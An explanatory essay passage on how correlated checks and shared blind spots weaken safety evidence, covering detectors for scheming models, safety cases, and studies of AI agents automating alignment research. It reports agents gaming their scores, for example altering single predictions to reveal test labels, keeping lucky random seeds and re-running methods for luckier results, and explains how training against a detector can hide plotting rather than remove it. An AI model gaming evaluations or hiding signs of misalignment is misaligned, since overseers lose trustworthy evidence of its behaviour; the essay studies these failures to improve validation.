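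$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.101$$

and the probability that a method with three passes is good falls to 0.729/(0.729 + 0.101), or about 88%. The risk that the team has accepted a bad method has risen from about 1% to 12%.

| Checks passed in a row | Method is good, independent checks | Method is good, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 95% | 88% |
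| 3 | 99% | 88% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 78% |

With the blind spot, further checks of the same kind add nothing after the second, and eventually they lower confidence. A good method will eventually fail a check by chance, but a bad method protected by the blind spot never will, so a long unbroken run of passes starts to look suspicious. In this example, a method that fails one of three checks is slightly more likely to be good (89%) than one that passes all three. If good methods never failed, extra passes would not lower confidence, but they still couldn't raise it above 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%.

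In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in police identity parades. In their model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of parades are so biased that nearly every witness picks the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. This result fits a rule in ancient Jewish law that a defendant in a capital case went free if all the judges voted to convict.

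The team can look for faults that several checks miss by running all its checks on methods it knows are bad, such as a critic trained to ignore statistical errors. *Calibrating alignment evals* recommends something similar for tests of AI systems, because a 97% pass rate means little until someone has measured how often the test catches known faults. Out of fifty bad methods, usually none would pass all three checks if the checks were independent, but about five would if the checks shared the blind spot above. But this only reveals blind spots for faults that the fifty methods have.

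### Checks that fail for different reasons

A check that the blind spot doesn't affect is worth much more than another check that shares it. After three passes with the shared blind spot, the odds that the method is good are about 7 to 1. Passing an unaffected fourth check would multiply those odds by 0.9/0.2 and raise the probability to 97%, whereas passing a fourth check with the same blind spot would lower it to 87%. The team could get an unaffected check by comparing some of the reports' conclusions with readings from a different sensor.

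Safety engineers call an argument "multi-legged" if it supports one claim with several lines of evidence. Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, compare this to running several versions of a program to make a system more reliable. Running several versions helps only to the extent that they don't all fail at once.

The same applies to AI safety techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. The paper then examines which conditions would make each of seven real techniques fail. Four of them, including RLHF and debate, depend on evaluation being easier than generation, so all four could fail on any task where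 it isn't. Six of the seven could fail if models behave well in training but generalise from it in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments.

Correlation can also make the usual calculation too pessimistic. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use, may need every one of its claims to hold. If ten claims each have a 95% chance of being true and are independent, the whole argument has about a 60% chance. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that a more thorough case, with more claims, will therefore tend to look weaker. But if one competent team is responsible for several of the claims, they may well all be true together, and 60% is too low.

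### Training on a check

All these figures assume that nobody trained or selected the method to pass the checks. Leike told Filan that developers need training methods, which make a system behave as intended, and separate validation methods, which provide independent evidence of whether the training worked. A test counts as validation only if developers never directly select the system for passing it. For example, developers might look inside a model for signs that it is secretly plotting against them. If they trained the model until the signs disappeared, they wouldn't know whether they had removed the plotting or only the signs.

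*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a worked example. Developers have a list of training ideas, of which 10% would produce an aligned model, meaning one with the aims they intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. However, it takes only a tiny change to make a misaligned model pass. If the developers save the test until training is over, the probability that a model which passes is aligned is

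$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

If they instead penalise the model during training for failing the test, the probability probably stays at about 10%, because the training will mostly turn misaligned models that fail into misaligned models that pass.

The developers can also discard each model that fails and try another idea from the list. The first model to pass is still 50% likely to be aligned, and it takes five or six attempts on average. One reader objected that the ideas won't be independent, because alignment may turn out to be easy, and many of them will work, or hard, and almost none will. Suppose there is an even chance that 19% of the ideas work or that only 1% do. The average is still 10%, but five failures in a row make the 1% case more likely, so a model that passes on the sixth attempt is only about 38% likely to be aligned.

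*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* disputes the general advice to hold a test back. The odds that a passing model is aligned depend on how common aligned models are and how well the test distinguishes them from misaligned ones, and training on the test can change both. If training on it from early on made 60% of models aligned, the developers would do better than 50%, even if every model passed and the test became useless. This is a good reason to train on some tests, but developers who do so can no longer use those tests as evidence, so they need others kept out of training.

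Picking the highest scorer from many candidates also weakens a check, though usually less than training on it does. Suppose the review team tries 150 versions of its critic that are all equally good, and chance alone moves each score by about 3 points. The highest-scoring version will score about 8 points above average. To find out how good it is, the team has to test it again on new reports.

### When AI systems do the safety research

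The hope of automating alignment research motivates much of the work on oversight. In 2023 Leike's plan at OpenAI was to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and have it work out how to align more capable systems, starting with its own successor. He wanted AI to do 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. People could then look closely at only a small part of the work.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that such a plan could go badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it:

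1. Before deploying a new model, developers need a reliable estimate of the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues aims of its own.
2. They can't safely put the model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so somebody has to judge what indirect evidence implies.
3. People's judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, and AI agents trained on it will make errors that reviewers don't notice.
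4. Even if each piece of research is correct, somebody has to combine the pieces, and their uncertainties are related in ways that are hard to see.
5. Developers could therefore get a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, and deploy a dangerous model because of it.

Human research has the same weaknesses, and science has progressed anyway. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory showed it was wrong. But a field can only correct itself this way if it survives its mistakes, and it might not survive even one mistake about a very capable model.

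Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents that each suggest the next model isn't scheming. No individual paper contains a mistake, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. If each paper doubles the odds that the model isn't scheming, ten independent papers would bring the probability of scheming down from 50% to about 0.1%. But if there is still a 10% chance after reading them all that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers carry no information, the probability of scheming is about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5%, which is fifty times higher.

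AI agents make such overlaps more likely because they share weights and training data, and they can write more papers than anyone could compare. Comparing the papers in pairs wouldn't be enough either, because a group of papers can be related even when no two of them are. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records each result and whether the two match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third.

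Debate and similar methods are meant to break a hard question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. The first is that some of the smaller questions still need difficult judgement, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Breaking up the question is still worthwhile if each part is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. The second obstacle is combining the answers. In a chain of logical deductions, one false step invalidates the argument, so a judge can examine the step in dispute. In a safety assessment, each answer is a probability, and every one of them can be reasonable while the combined estimate is badly wrong. Developers could keep the calculation simple by relying on a few key papers, but if an AI agent chooses the papers, they have to trust its choice.

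Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about part of the field. He thinks that much alignment research is empirical and looks like ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that even routine experiments involve many small judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them. The best evidence for Carlsmith's optimism comes from two studies in which AI agents did empirical alignment research that was scored numerically.

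### Automated researchers with a score to raise

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weak one. The strong model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, the measure introduced earlier for experiments that use small models in place of people. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings, reaching 0.97 after five days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

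The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set was no longer an independent check. Some exploited this by changing the prediction for a single example and seeing whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label, or by trying many random starting points and keeping the one that happened to score highest. On coding problems, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, and on mathematics problems one noticed that the most common answer was usually right. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, but they detected and disqualified the entries that used them. Some of the tricks also worked on test questions from a different source, so an ordinary test of generalisation would not have exposed them.

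Trying a method on a new kind of task is a stronger test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem that is unusually well suited to automation because success has a single objective measure.

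The study that followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered a wider range of problems and separated its tests more carefully. For each of ten known failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model on three to five public benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was again the share of a gap closed, this time between the untrained model and a perfect result. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any one benchmark showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

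Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The transfer tests were in three stages:

- **A benchmark the agents never saw.** The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model.
- **Larger models.** The researchers took the leading methods, chose the one that did best on the unseen benchmark, and applied it to models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvement carried over.
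- **Open-ended audits.** In a tool called Petri, an AI auditor invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge scores the result. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

The researchers had used the unseen benchmark to choose among methods, so they no longer counted it as the final test and used Petri instead, which had played no part in the choice. This is the distinction between training and validation that Leike described. The researchers also found that methods tuned on only one benchmark did not generalise, which is a practical reason to use several different checks.

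The agents, the monitor that read their code, and the auditor and judge in Petri may still share blind spots because they were all Claude models. The check on general abilities could miss a drop of 11 to 13 points, and the models' measured ability to follow instructions did fall somewhat for all ten failures. The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents re-running the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result.

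The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers proposed ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best attempt biases the figure upwards.

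In their most ambitious experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents were trying to raise this Petri score, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the audits in the main study. The researchers did reject versions that had become more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

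Chen and colleagues caution that all their evaluations are "only proxies for deployment misalignment". They did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks, and they say the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

### From measurable problems to the rest

The two studies are strong evidence that AI agents can find better training methods when a program scores each attempt, but much weaker evidence that the same agents can be trusted with research nobody can score. Both studies used the score to judge ideas, so an agent with poor judgement could succeed by trying enough ideas. Anthropic itself suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. Without a score, somebody has to judge which ideas are good, and the models tested in *TASTE* were worse than researchers at predicting which safety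 proposals experts would prefer.

Suppose an agent with sound judgement on fuzzy questions would succeed at a scored task 90% of the time, and an agent without it 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, success would raise the probability of sound judgement only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, while failure would lower it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or 33%. Leike made the same point about aligning current models in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, where he argued that failing at this easier problem would be a bad sign for harder ones, but succeeding wouldn't guarantee much.

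Safety tests of individual models have a similar problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses an argument from Google DeepMind that a model lacks the abilities needed to scheme. Other researchers weighed the evidence and found that the model's results on proxy tasks only weakly confirmed the stronger claims about what it could do in actual use.

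Success on measurable problems could still help indirectly. If the agents found a general way to train strong models from weak labels, developers could use it to train models for fuzzy research, where they have only weak human labels. Wen and colleagues chose their problem partly for this reason. This plan assumes that a method that works where researchers can check the result also works where they can't. So far, the agents' methods have transferred unevenly even between tasks that researchers can check.

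Bowkis and colleagues suggest two experiments that would test judgement more directly. In the first, agents would get the notes and code from research projects that finished too recently to be in their training data, and would be tested on whether they reach the right conclusions. In the second, agents would forecast sets of related events, which would test whether they can combine correlated evidence. If an agent with sound judgement would pass such a test 90% of the time and one without it 30% of the time, a pass would raise the probability of sound judgement from 50% to 75%.
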